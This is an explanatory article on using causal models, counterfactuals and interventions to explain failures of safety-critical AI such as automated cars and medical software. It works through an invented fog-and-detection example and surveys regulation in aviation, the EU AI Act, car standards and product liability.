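# Causal reasoning as a basis for explanations in safety-critical AI systems

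## What a causal explanation is

A causal explanation of an event identifies what produced it and supports claims about what would have happened if something had been different. AI researchers compute such explanations from causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations or probabilities that describe how each variable depends on the ones that produce it. An analyst can use the model to work out the effect of changing a variable. Causal explanations are most needed for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, such as automated cars, flight controls and software that helps doctors diagnose patients. Most current work builds on a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1990s onwards.

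Suppose an automated car driving through fog detects a stopped truck late, brakes, and hits it anyway. People will ask why the car crashed, what would have prevented the crash, and whether the same thing will happen again. The manufacturer will also want to know whether a better detector is worth building. Records of past drives can show that late detections and collisions tend to occur together, which is enough to predict that a car is more likely to crash after a late detection. But they don't establish whether earlier detection would have prevented this crash, since fog may have caused both the late detection and the crash.

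Cases like this have happened. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, a Tesla driver-assistance system that a human driver has to supervise, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the number of crashes had reached nine. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, the software failed to detect that conditions were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

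### Three levels of causal question

*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely a collision is given that detection was late. The answer is a conditional probability, P(collision | late detection).

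An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it. For example, engineers might ask how often cars would collide if they were fitted with a detector that is never late. Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x), where the "do" distinguishes making detection timely from only observing that it was timely.

A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. This car detected the truck late and hit it; would it have hit the truck had detection been on time? Interventional questions typically look ahead and counterfactual ones look back, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) puts it. Lawyers know the backward-looking kind well. Pearl's example is the civil court that holds a defendant responsible for an injury if, but for the defendant's action, it would more likely than not never have occurred. (The test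 goes wrong when two causes were each enough to do the damage, which is one reason researchers have worked out a more careful definition of an actual cause.)

Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about observations and interventions, but the reverse is not generally true. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Old sales data are a poor guide, because earlier price rises happened under market conditions that may also have changed what customers bought. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result. For any causal model, there is another that generates the same observational data but gives different answers about interventions. For almost every model, there is another that agrees with it on every observation and every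 possible experiment but disagrees on counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states that each step up the ladder of causation requires strictly stronger assumptions or data. More data of the same kind or more computing power does not help with this.

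Pearl concludes that machine-learning systems which work only from associations cannot reason about new actions or give causal explanations, and *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly claims that standard machine-learning models can generally handle only observational questions. The limit is only on what anyone can conclude from a given kind of evidence, and a learning system can have better evidence than passive records. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results, at the level of intervention. A network that has learned only to predict what comes next in recorded drives lacks evidence of this kind, however accurate its predictions are.

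### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives all three kinds of question a definite answer. Bareinboim and colleagues define it as having four parts: a set of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; a set of modelled variables V; a function for each modelled variable, which computes its value from some of the other modelled variables and some of the background ones; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Once the background variables have values, the functions determine the values of the modelled variables, so all the randomness in the model comes from the background variables.

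For the car, the modelled variables are fog F, late detection L and collision C, each equal to 1 if the thing occurs and 0 if not. The functions are

$$F \leftarrow f_F(U_F), \qquad L \leftarrow f_L(F, U_L), \qquad C \leftarrow f_C(L, F, U_C)$$

where $U_L$ stands for everything besides fog that affects detection (the colour of the truck, say) and $U_C$ for everything else that affects whether the car hits it. The arrows are there because these are assignments, and an ordinary equation can be read in either direction. Fog delays detection, but delaying detection doesn't bring on fog. Pearl remarks that only a few decades ago scientists had no way to write down mathematically that mud does not cause rain.

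The causal graph of the model has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input. In this example, the arrows are fog → late detection, fog → collision and late detection → collision. The graph shows the inputs of each function but not its form, which makes the graph much easier to obtain, whether from experts or from an algorithm that searches data for it. The strong claims in a graph are the missing arrows. To leave out an arrow from L to F is to claim that no change to the detector will ever alter the weather, and to leave out any further common cause of L and C is to claim that fog is the only one.

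To represent do(L = 0), an analyst replaces the function for L with L ← 0, which removes every arrow into L on the graph. The other functions and the distribution of the background variables stay the same. This requires a substantive assumption about the world, namely that replacing the detector does not change how fog and lateness produce collisions.

How much of the causal model an analyst needs depends on the question. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), a causal graph and its probabilities are enough for questions about interventions, but counterfactual questions require structural equations.

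### How much does late detection matter?

Now some invented numbers. Each "encounter" is one occasion on which a car meets an obstacle in its lane. There is fog in 20% of encounters. Detection is late in half of the foggy ones and in 5% of the others. The four possible situations then look like this:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, late detection | 0.10 | 0.40 |
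| Fog, timely detection | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No fog, late detection | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| No fog, timely detection | 0.76 | 0.02 |

An analyst with a large log of encounters would first compare collision rates with and without late detection:

$$P(C{=}1 \mid L{=}1) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.04 \times 0.20}{0.14} \approx 0.343$$

$$P(C{=}1 \mid L{=}0) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.76 \times 0.02}{0.86} \approx 0.029$$

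The difference is about 0.314, but the comparison is unfair because the two groups of encounters had different weather. About 71% of the late detections happened in fog, against 12% of the timely ones, and fog makes collisions more likely even when detection is on time. Fog is a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Here late detection does affect collisions, so the observed difference combines that effect with the spurious correlation created by fog.

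To separate them, imagine making detection late in every encounter, then timely in every encounter, with the weather left alone. In both cases 20% of encounters are foggy:

$$P(C{=}1 \mid do(L{=}1)) = 0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.20 = 0.24$$

$$P(C{=}1 \mid do(L{=}0)) = 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.036$$

The causal difference is 0.204, so the raw correlation overstates the effect of late detection by about half. It overstates the gain from replacing an always-late detector with one that is never late by the same proportion.

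The qualification about "always late" matters to a manufacturer because the cars in the example are late in only 14% of encounters. Their overall collision rate is 0.073, and a detector that was never late would reduce that to 0.036. Using the observed rate for timely detections as the forecast would give 0.029. This error is smaller than the one in the comparison of extremes, but it still overstates the new detector's benefit.

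What these sums use is the adjustment formula:

$$P(C{=}c \mid do(L{=}l)) = \sum_f P(C{=}c \mid L{=}l, F{=}f)\, P(F{=}f)$$

The observed rate and the adjustment formula average the same collision probabilities and differ only in their weights. The observed rate weights each kind of weather by how common it is among encounters with that kind of detection, P(F = f | L = l), while the adjustment formula weights it by how common it is overall.

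The formula is valid only for the right choice of variables to adjust for. Pearl (2013), in *The Mathematics of Causal Inference*, gives a test called the back-door criterion, which has two conditions. None of the chosen variables may be an effect of the supposed cause. And together they must block every back-door path, meaning every route through the graph that connects cause and outcome and has an arrow pointing into the cause. In the fog graph there is one such path, L ← F → C, and adjusting for F blocks it. (The data must also contain late and timely detections in each kind of weather, or there is nothing to average.)

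Either condition can easily fail. If speed also matters, because a fast car has less time to detect the truck and needs more road to stop, then L ← speed → C is a second back-door path, and 0.204 is wrong unless the analyst adjusts for speed too. The estimate would also be wrong if the analyst adjusted for how hard the car braked. Hard braking is partly an effect of late detection, so comparing only cars that braked equally hard would hide part of the harm from late detection. Adjusting for more variables doesn't always fix the estimate, even when none of them is an effect of the cause. Pearl gives a graph in which adjusting for one variable leaves a spurious path open, because that variable is a common effect of two others and holding it fixed makes them correlate.

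No amount of driving data would reveal the missing confounder in this example. Pearl discusses a graph of the same shape, in which one variable affects both a treatment and recovery, and points out that it has no testable implications. An arrow connects every pair of variables, so the graph is compatible with any data. The figure of 0.204 therefore depends entirely on the assumption that fog is the only common cause.

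Getting the confounding wrong can reverse the apparent direction of an effect as well as inflate its size. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors tend to give a drug to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it. The drug helps resistant patients but harms the other three-quarters of the population. A diagnostic program that had learned only the correlation would recommend the drug to some patients who would die from taking it.

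When some common causes are unmeasured, an analyst may still be able to estimate a causal effect. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains "do" into one that doesn't. Mathematicians have proved the rules complete, meaning that if they cannot remove the "do", no method can estimate the effect from observational data without further assumptions. For example, Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph and the same observational data, but the same intervention produces the outcome with probability 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other. If there are no hidden common causes, every interventional question can be answered from the graph and the data, but they add that most real-world settings violate this condition.

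### Replaying a single crash

Pearl gives a three-step procedure for working out whether earlier detection would have saved the people in the foggy crash, which can't be determined from an average over encounters. The analyst first uses the evidence to update what is known about the background variables, a step Pearl calls abduction. The analyst then replaces the function for the variable in question with the value it might have had, and finally runs the altered model forward to predict the outcome.

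A deterministic version of the crash shows what each step does. Every car approaches at 20 metres per second and brakes fully from the moment it detects the truck, which is 60 metres away if detection is on time and 30 metres away if it is late. Fog always makes detection late and nothing else does. The brakes slow the car at a constant rate a, which depends on the grip of the road. If d is the distance at which braking starts, the car's speed w on reaching the truck satisfies

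$$w^2 = 20^2 - 2ad$$

and if the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops without hitting anything. The background variables are the weather and the grip.

Suppose the log shows fog, late detection and an impact at 10 metres per second. The updating step gives 100 = 400 − 60a, so a was 5 metres per second squared. Nobody measured the grip of the road, but we can infer it from the impact speed. The intervention step replaces the rule "late if foggy" with "on time" and keeps the fog and the grip as they were. The prediction step computes 400 − 2 × 5 × 60, which is negative, so the car would have stopped before reaching the obstacle. It would have stopped after 40 metres, with 20 to spare, so there would have been no crash without the late detection.

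A second car, in the same fog and with the same late detection, hits a truck at 17 metres per second. For this car, the updating step gives a grip of only 1.85, as on ice. Even with timely detection, it would have hit the truck at about 13 metres per second. The two crashes have different explanations and call for different repairs, but they would look identical in a table that records only fog, late detection and collision.

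With only the probabilities in the earlier table, an analyst can give only a range for the probability that timely detection would have prevented a given late-detection crash in fog. Of 1,000 foggy encounters, 400 would end in a collision if detection were late in all of them, and 100 would if it were timely in all of them. If those 100 are all among the 400, as in cases like the icy road where nothing would have helped, timely detection would have prevented 300 of the 400 crashes, or 75%. If they are entirely different encounters, in which early detection leads to a sudden stop and the car behind runs into this one, timely detection would have prevented all 400. The probability therefore lies between 75% and 100%, and neither driving records nor experiments that only compare collision rates can narrow that range. An engineer who can rule out crashes caused by early detection can settle on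 75%, but ruling them out is a claim about mechanism. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* is about such ranges, for cases where the evidence doesn't determine a single answer.

Even complete observational and trial data sometimes leave the probability that a treatment caused a death anywhere from 0 to 1. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a patient who took a treatment and died, and two models that agree on all observational data and on the result of every trial. The treatment has no average effect in either model. In one the patient would have died anyway, while in the other the patient would certainly have lived without the treatment.

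Investigators still ask for counterfactuals, because blame and repair depend on them. In 2024, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects degraded visibility. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it at the time. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks a similar question about another change, a way of processing camera signals that Tesla has said eliminates the degradation from glare. Tesla must assess whether this change would have improved detection and the system's response in each crash, and explain why if it cannot tell. In August, the agency gave Tesla more time for some of its answers in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

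### What the explanation is about

"Why did the car crash?" is ambiguous because people who ask it may have quite different sets of variables in mind. The mathematics doesn't remove this ambiguity, since the same definitions of intervention and counterfactual apply to any set of variables.

A person who asks for an explanation may be asking about the world. Fog, grip and the position of the truck are facts about the road, and the relevant interventions are physical, such as gritting the road or moving the truck. In medicine, the equivalent question is what made the patient ill. A causal model of this kind can be correct whether or not an AI system is involved.

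Someone who wants an explanation may instead be asking about the AI system's computation, such as why the detector output "road clear" for two seconds when there was a truck in the image. The variables are then pixels, values inside a neural network and the threshold that a confidence score has to pass. An engineer intervenes by editing the image or overwriting an internal value. Counterfactuals are far easier to check here than elsewhere, because an engineer who has saved a program's inputs, settings and random numbers can re-run it with one thing changed. Pearl observes that nobody can re-run an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

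Causal relations in a system's computation can differ from those in the world, and can even run in the opposite direction. On the road, a truck's presence causes its brake lights to be there. In a detector, the brake lights in the image may cause the output "truck". The brake lights would then explain why the detector reported a truck, but not why the truck was there.

Third, they may be asking about the combined system in its surroundings, which includes the software, the car, the driver, the warnings on the display and surrounding traffic. NHTSA's letter to Tesla contains requests of all three kinds. The agency asks for the visibility range and fog density at which performance figures apply, the software logic that detects and classifies degraded visibility, and the system's effect on what it calls the driver's perception-action loop, roughly how drivers notice a problem and respond to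 it.

A fix that improves the computation can fail in the combined system. Suppose the manufacturer installs the detector that is never late, and drivers become less attentive because they find it reliable. If the collision probability with timely detection rises from 0.10 to 0.15 in fog and from 0.02 to 0.04 in clear weather, the overall rate falls only from 0.073 to 0.062, not to the 0.036 calculated earlier. Every statement about why the detector works better is still true, but the function for collisions, which the earlier calculation treated as fixed, has changed. A change that leaves the computation alone can also affect the combined system. The agency also asks Tesla why, in 2024, it turned its degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. That change need not affect the detector, but it could still affect how many cars crash.

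## What safety-critical use requires of an explanation

People in different roles need explanations of safety-critical AI systems, and an explanation that helps one person may be useless to another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explainability for developers, end users, and the people who govern and maintain a system afterwards, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026). Investigators and injured people also need explanations after an accident.

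### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

Developers, and the safety assessors who check their work, want to know why a system gets cases right or wrong and whether it will keep doing so in untested conditions. They have weeks or months, can re-run the software as often as they like, and don't mind a long explanation. But their mistakes affect every copy of the system. If they wrongly conclude that a detector recognises trucks by their shape, for example, every car in the fleet will have the same weakness.

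An operator, such as a driver or pilot, wants to know whether to rely on the system right now. In the first of the two foggy crashes above, the car needed 40 metres to stop, so a driver who learned of the truck at 60 metres would have had one second to start braking. That is too little time to read about confidence thresholds, so the most useful explanation is about as short as "cameras impaired, brake". If the message is wrong, the driver may trust a blind system or brake hard in front of other traffic. An air traffic controller with a few minutes to act can use more detail, such as which two aircraft are converging and how the suggested turn would separate them.

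Accident investigators have months or years to ask what caused a particular event and what would have prevented it, and a wrong answer leads to the wrong repair. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using the record of where she had been, so it didn't correctly predict her path, and better sensors alone would probably not have fixed that.

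A regulator has to decide whether a type of product may go on sale and whether it may stay on sale. Approving an unsafe product puts everyone at risk, but a wrong refusal can keep out a system that would have saved lives. Regulators also get most of their information from companies with an interest in the decision. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office can order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises directly, and can fine them for misleading replies.

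An injured person wants to know whether a fault in the product caused the injury. A lawsuit may give them years to find out, but they start without access to the logs or the code. A wrong explanation can leave them without compensation or make the manufacturer pay for harm it didn't cause.

### Properties of a usable explanation

All of these people need a faithful explanation, one that reports what produced the output and doesn't just sound plausible. Faithfulness is a concern with driving models that write out their reasons, because the reasons don't always match what the car does.

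A faithful explanation describes the system's computation, but most users also want to know about the road or the patient. "The detector reported a truck because of the brake lights" may be faithful, yet it suggests that the detector could miss a truck with broken lights. If an explanation claims that something would have changed the outcome, someone must have tested the causal link behind that claim. The best test is to change the supposed cause and see what happens. Where that is impossible, the analyst has to use methods like the adjustment formula and state their assumptions.

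The explanation also has to include its uncertainty. In the fog example, timely detection would have prevented between 75% and 100% of the late-detection crashes, and an investigator should report that whole range. A driver can't use a range, but the warning's designers can when they decide how readily the car should alert the driver.

Investigators for the manufacturer and for the injured person should be able to get the same explanation from the same logs. Some popular methods can fail to meet this requirement because they estimate the importance of each input from random variations of the case, so a second run can rank the inputs differently. Using the same random numbers each time makes the ranking repeatable but no more reliable. Investigators can re-run the system itself only if the manufacturer arranged before the accident to save what the re-run requires.

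Timeliness conflicts with most of the other requirements, because a thorough causal analysis takes longer than an operator has. The practical solution is for engineers to do the analysis in advance and prepare a small set of messages for the situations that matter.

Finally, the system must warn people when it is outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which its makers intended it to work. An explanation computed from a fogged camera image can be faithful to the system's reasoning and still mislead people about the road. NHTSA found failures to warn in Tesla's software, where visibility alerts came late or not at all. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that an aircraft's AI system may stop answering at the limits of its domain, or invent a solution without telling the user.

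### Aviation rules

Aircraft makers get conventional software approved partly by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the code back to the requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this tracing fails for a neural network because the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the resulting weights.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers "operational explainability", which concerns the people who use a system in service. EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. Organisations would have to keep traceable records to support investigations. EASA would not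 allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service, and it is limiting, at first, how critical an AI system's function may be. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation site, places the explainability requirement in DS.AI.170, an article on human-centred design, and reports that systems whose failure could be catastrophic are outside the scope for now.

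In June 2026, EASA released the third issue of its AI concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). It extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is there to read an explanation in flight, the records for investigators matter more. EASA has said a second proposal will connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. A separate industry standard, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026.

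In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level "fit for the safety and operational context". In its 2024 guidance, the agency also expects developers to consider how urgent the situation is when they decide when an explanation should appear. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Its joint position paper with IFALPA, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), treats transparent and explainable systems as a regulatory priority. None of these positions amounts to a demand for causal explanations.

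### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has three articles on explanation, and they require less than people often assume. Under Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and how to read the logs. The provider must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable", and the article does not mention the causes of an output. The closest it comes to requiring causal information is that the provider must list known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. An entry such as "Fog reduces detection range" would be a causal claim about the system that an engineer can test.

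Article 14 of the same European Commission text requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not specify which interpretation tools to use, and whether explanations reduce automation bias is an empirical question.

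Article 86 of the European Commission's text gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A deployer could presumably satisfy this by saying that a triage program gave a patient low priority and a nurse followed it, without working out what would have changed the program's output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the right matters only where EU data-protection law doesn't already give a right to an explanation.

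Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in point 2, critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights. If such a system contributes to a collision, Article 86 gives the injured people no right to an explanation from whoever runs the lights.

Aircraft and cars come under product laws in Section B of Annex I, not under Annex III. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to Section B products, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 are not among them. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, into account when it writes certain aviation and vehicle rules. This duty does not include the right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in a different chapter.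 The 2026 regulation also moves machinery to Section B. Medical devices stay in Section A, so Articles 13 and 14 will apply directly to many of them, although the Commission can limit requirements that device law already covers equally well.

The regulation also postpones the main obligations. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. A system whose type was lawfully on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The regulation does not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before then.

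### Rules for cars and medical devices

Engineering standards for cars address causes much more than the AI Act does. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a truck on its side, that can set off a chain of events leading to dangerous behaviour. Calling something a triggering condition is a causal claim, and the standard calls for tests to support it. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to AI and includes analysis of how AI errors arise and how they could violate a safety requirement. Both standards are meant for developers and assessors, and neither gives a driver or an injured person a right to see the analysis.

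UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, also requires a little causal information. The car must record when the system asks the driver to take over and the reason, chosen from a fixed list that includes an unplanned event, a system failure and an unavailable driver. This helps an investigator establish who was driving, but "unplanned event" doesn't explain why the system couldn't handle the event. A UN working party has since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report on them.

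In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as the clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The principles are not binding, and a manufacturer could follow them without knowing which causes produce a given output. US law goes a little further for some software that advises doctors, exempting it from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That basis could be a correlation in past records, so the condition does not guarantee a causal explanation.

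### Explanations in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the car avoids stopped vehicles in its operating conditions", into claims narrow enough for a test or analysis to support. Explanations can support some of these claims. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares this use to structural inspection, because explanations can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on spurious correlations, which an accuracy score doesn't reveal.

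Explanations are better at exposing flaws in a safety case than at proving that it has none. Suppose a safety case contains the claim that a detector recognises trucks by features that all trucks have. Engineers edit the brake lights out of images of trucks and find that the detector misses a third of them. The claim is false, however well the detector scored on the original images. Finding every truck would have supported the claim less strongly than these misses refute it, because the detector might still depend on something that nobody thought to edit.

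In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Yan Jia, John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York used the example of their system for advising when to take a patient off a ventilator. They used explanation methods to produce evidence about the trained model and showed where that evidence fits in a safety argument. Clinicians could then compare what the model relied on with what they know about breathing and recovery. This comparison helps because nobody can completely specify the right answer for every patient. The team concluded that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but not sufficient on their own. Clinicians can also agree with the model and be wrong, so a safety case needs to record separately whether anyone has tested the causal links.

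### Proof of causation in court

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. For an AI system, proving causation could require a causal analysis that an outsider cannot do.

The directive eases the burden of proof in stages. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal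 link or both are likely. Under the directive's recitals, claimants don't have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

In the invented fog example, a claimant who had established that late detection was a defect could point to the range of 75% to 100%. If "likely" means more probable than not, that range is enough. The maker of the car on the icy road could use the counterfactual calculation to answer that the car would still have hit the truck even with timely detection. But the impact would have been at 13 metres per second instead of 17, so the parties might then argue about how much worse the late detection made the injuries.

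Under these rules, a manufacturer that can't explain why its car failed may lose the case for that reason. A manufacturer has a chance of rebutting the presumption if it kept good logs and can replay the crash. The directive therefore gives manufacturers a financial reason to build explainable systems, though it doesn't require anyone to do so.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that demands for explanation are often misplaced, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it works, and that the mechanism of lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Doctors have also adopted treatments because a theory of the disease made them seem sensible, and later found that they were useless or harmful.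 A plausible explanation is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that a treatment works. If regulators insist on explanations and so exclude a more accurate system, patients may die. London thinks regulators should instead require careful validation of a system's accuracy for a defined use.

Doctors' use of lithium is a good argument against requiring an account of mechanism, but it doesn't show that medicine can do without causal knowledge. Doctors trust lithium because of trials in which researchers gave it to some patients and not to others. Those trials provide evidence about an intervention, whereas a diagnostic program's accuracy on past records is only evidence about association. If the program's output will decide who gets treatment, the equivalent of a drug trial is to compare patients whose doctors use the program with patients whose doctors don't.

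*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes several models that researchers trained on hospital records in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. One model, which consisted of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, but sending them home would have been dangerous. Tests on the same hospital's records would not have exposed the mistake, since the pattern made predictions on those records more accurate. A neural network was the most accurate of the models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that they couldn't see.

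Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, draws a stronger conclusion from such problems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues against post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a system not built to give any. An explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it, but one that matches in only 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. When many different models do about equally well on a dataset, she argues, at least one is likely to be simple enough for people to understand. Her best evidence comes from data in tables, such as criminal or medical records. She also describes interpretable networks for images, but a system that drives from several cameras is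 a much harder case. An interpretable model also need not be a causal one. Doctors could read the asthma rule, but this helped only because they knew why it was wrong.

Safety engineers have a different reply to London, which is that testing can't measure failures that are rare enough. If a system fails at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability that it gets through m miles without a failure is

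$$e^{-\lambda m}$$

which drops below 5% when m is about 3/λ. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, and they estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years. A common target for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems is less than one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. A major software update could make much of the evidence obsolete.

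Engineers also cannot test every combination of conditions. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps in a system's operating conditions, and suggests dividing those conditions into small boxes and checking each one. But ten conditions with ten ranges each make ten billion boxes.

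London's position is therefore strongest where failures are common enough to count and conditions change little. If a diagnostic program is wrong for 5% of patients, a trial with 3,000 of them will measure its error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, and no explanation could provide as good an estimate. For fatal crashes and airliners, engineers have to supplement testing with arguments about why the system will behave well in untested conditions. An explanation with a tested causal basis can support such an argument, though the explanation may also fail in new conditions.

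Mathematical proof is sometimes an alternative to both. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also states that no finite test set can certify a system across a large range of inputs. It describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Those networks take a handful of numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so researchers can state exactly what the networks should do. Nobody has an exact definition of a truck in terms of pixels, so it is much harder to specify what a proof about a camera-based detector should show.

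## Knowledge bases that hold causal and correlational links

An engineer who tests whether a detector relies on brake lights, or calculates what a better detector would achieve, starts with some idea of what might cause what. A program that computes explanations needs the same knowledge in a form it can use. Researchers usually put it in a knowledge base, a store of facts and relations that a program can query and reason over. A knowledge base that consists of linked entities, such as "fog" and "late detection", is also a knowledge graph.

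Most such knowledge bases need correlational links as well as causal ones. Suppose an investigator has a log that records a late detection but not the weather. In the earlier example, 71% of late detections happened in fog, so there was probably fog. The correlation is enough for that inference. To decide what to fix, however, the investigator has to know that fog causes late detection and not the reverse, because a faster detector would not reduce the fog.

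Doctors need both kinds of link too. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) lists nine types of explanation that a clinician might want from health software. A statistical explanation might give the percentage of similar patients who recovered after a treatment. A counterfactual explanation might cover whether the advice would change if the patient had a high risk of heart disease. Chari and colleagues think software should combine several types, since each answers a different question.

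### What an entry has to record

With the invented figures from the fog example, a causal entry and a correlational one might look like this:

| Field | Causal entry | Correlational entry |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Fog delays detection | Late detection suggests fog |
| Direction of cause | From fog to late detection | None claimed |
| Strength | Detection is late in 50% of foggy encounters and 5% of others | There is fog in 71% of late detections and 12% of timely ones |
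| Conditions | This detector and these cameras | The same, on roads where 20% of encounters are foggy |
| Source | Track tests in artificial fog | Fleet log |
| Causal? | Yes | No |

The correlational entry has an extra condition because its strength depends on how common fog is. Anyone who knows the causal entry and the frequency of fog can calculate it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(F{=}1 \mid L{=}1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.71$$

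If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region where 40% of encounters happen in fog, the same sum gives 0.87. The causal entry does not change unless the fog there is thicker.

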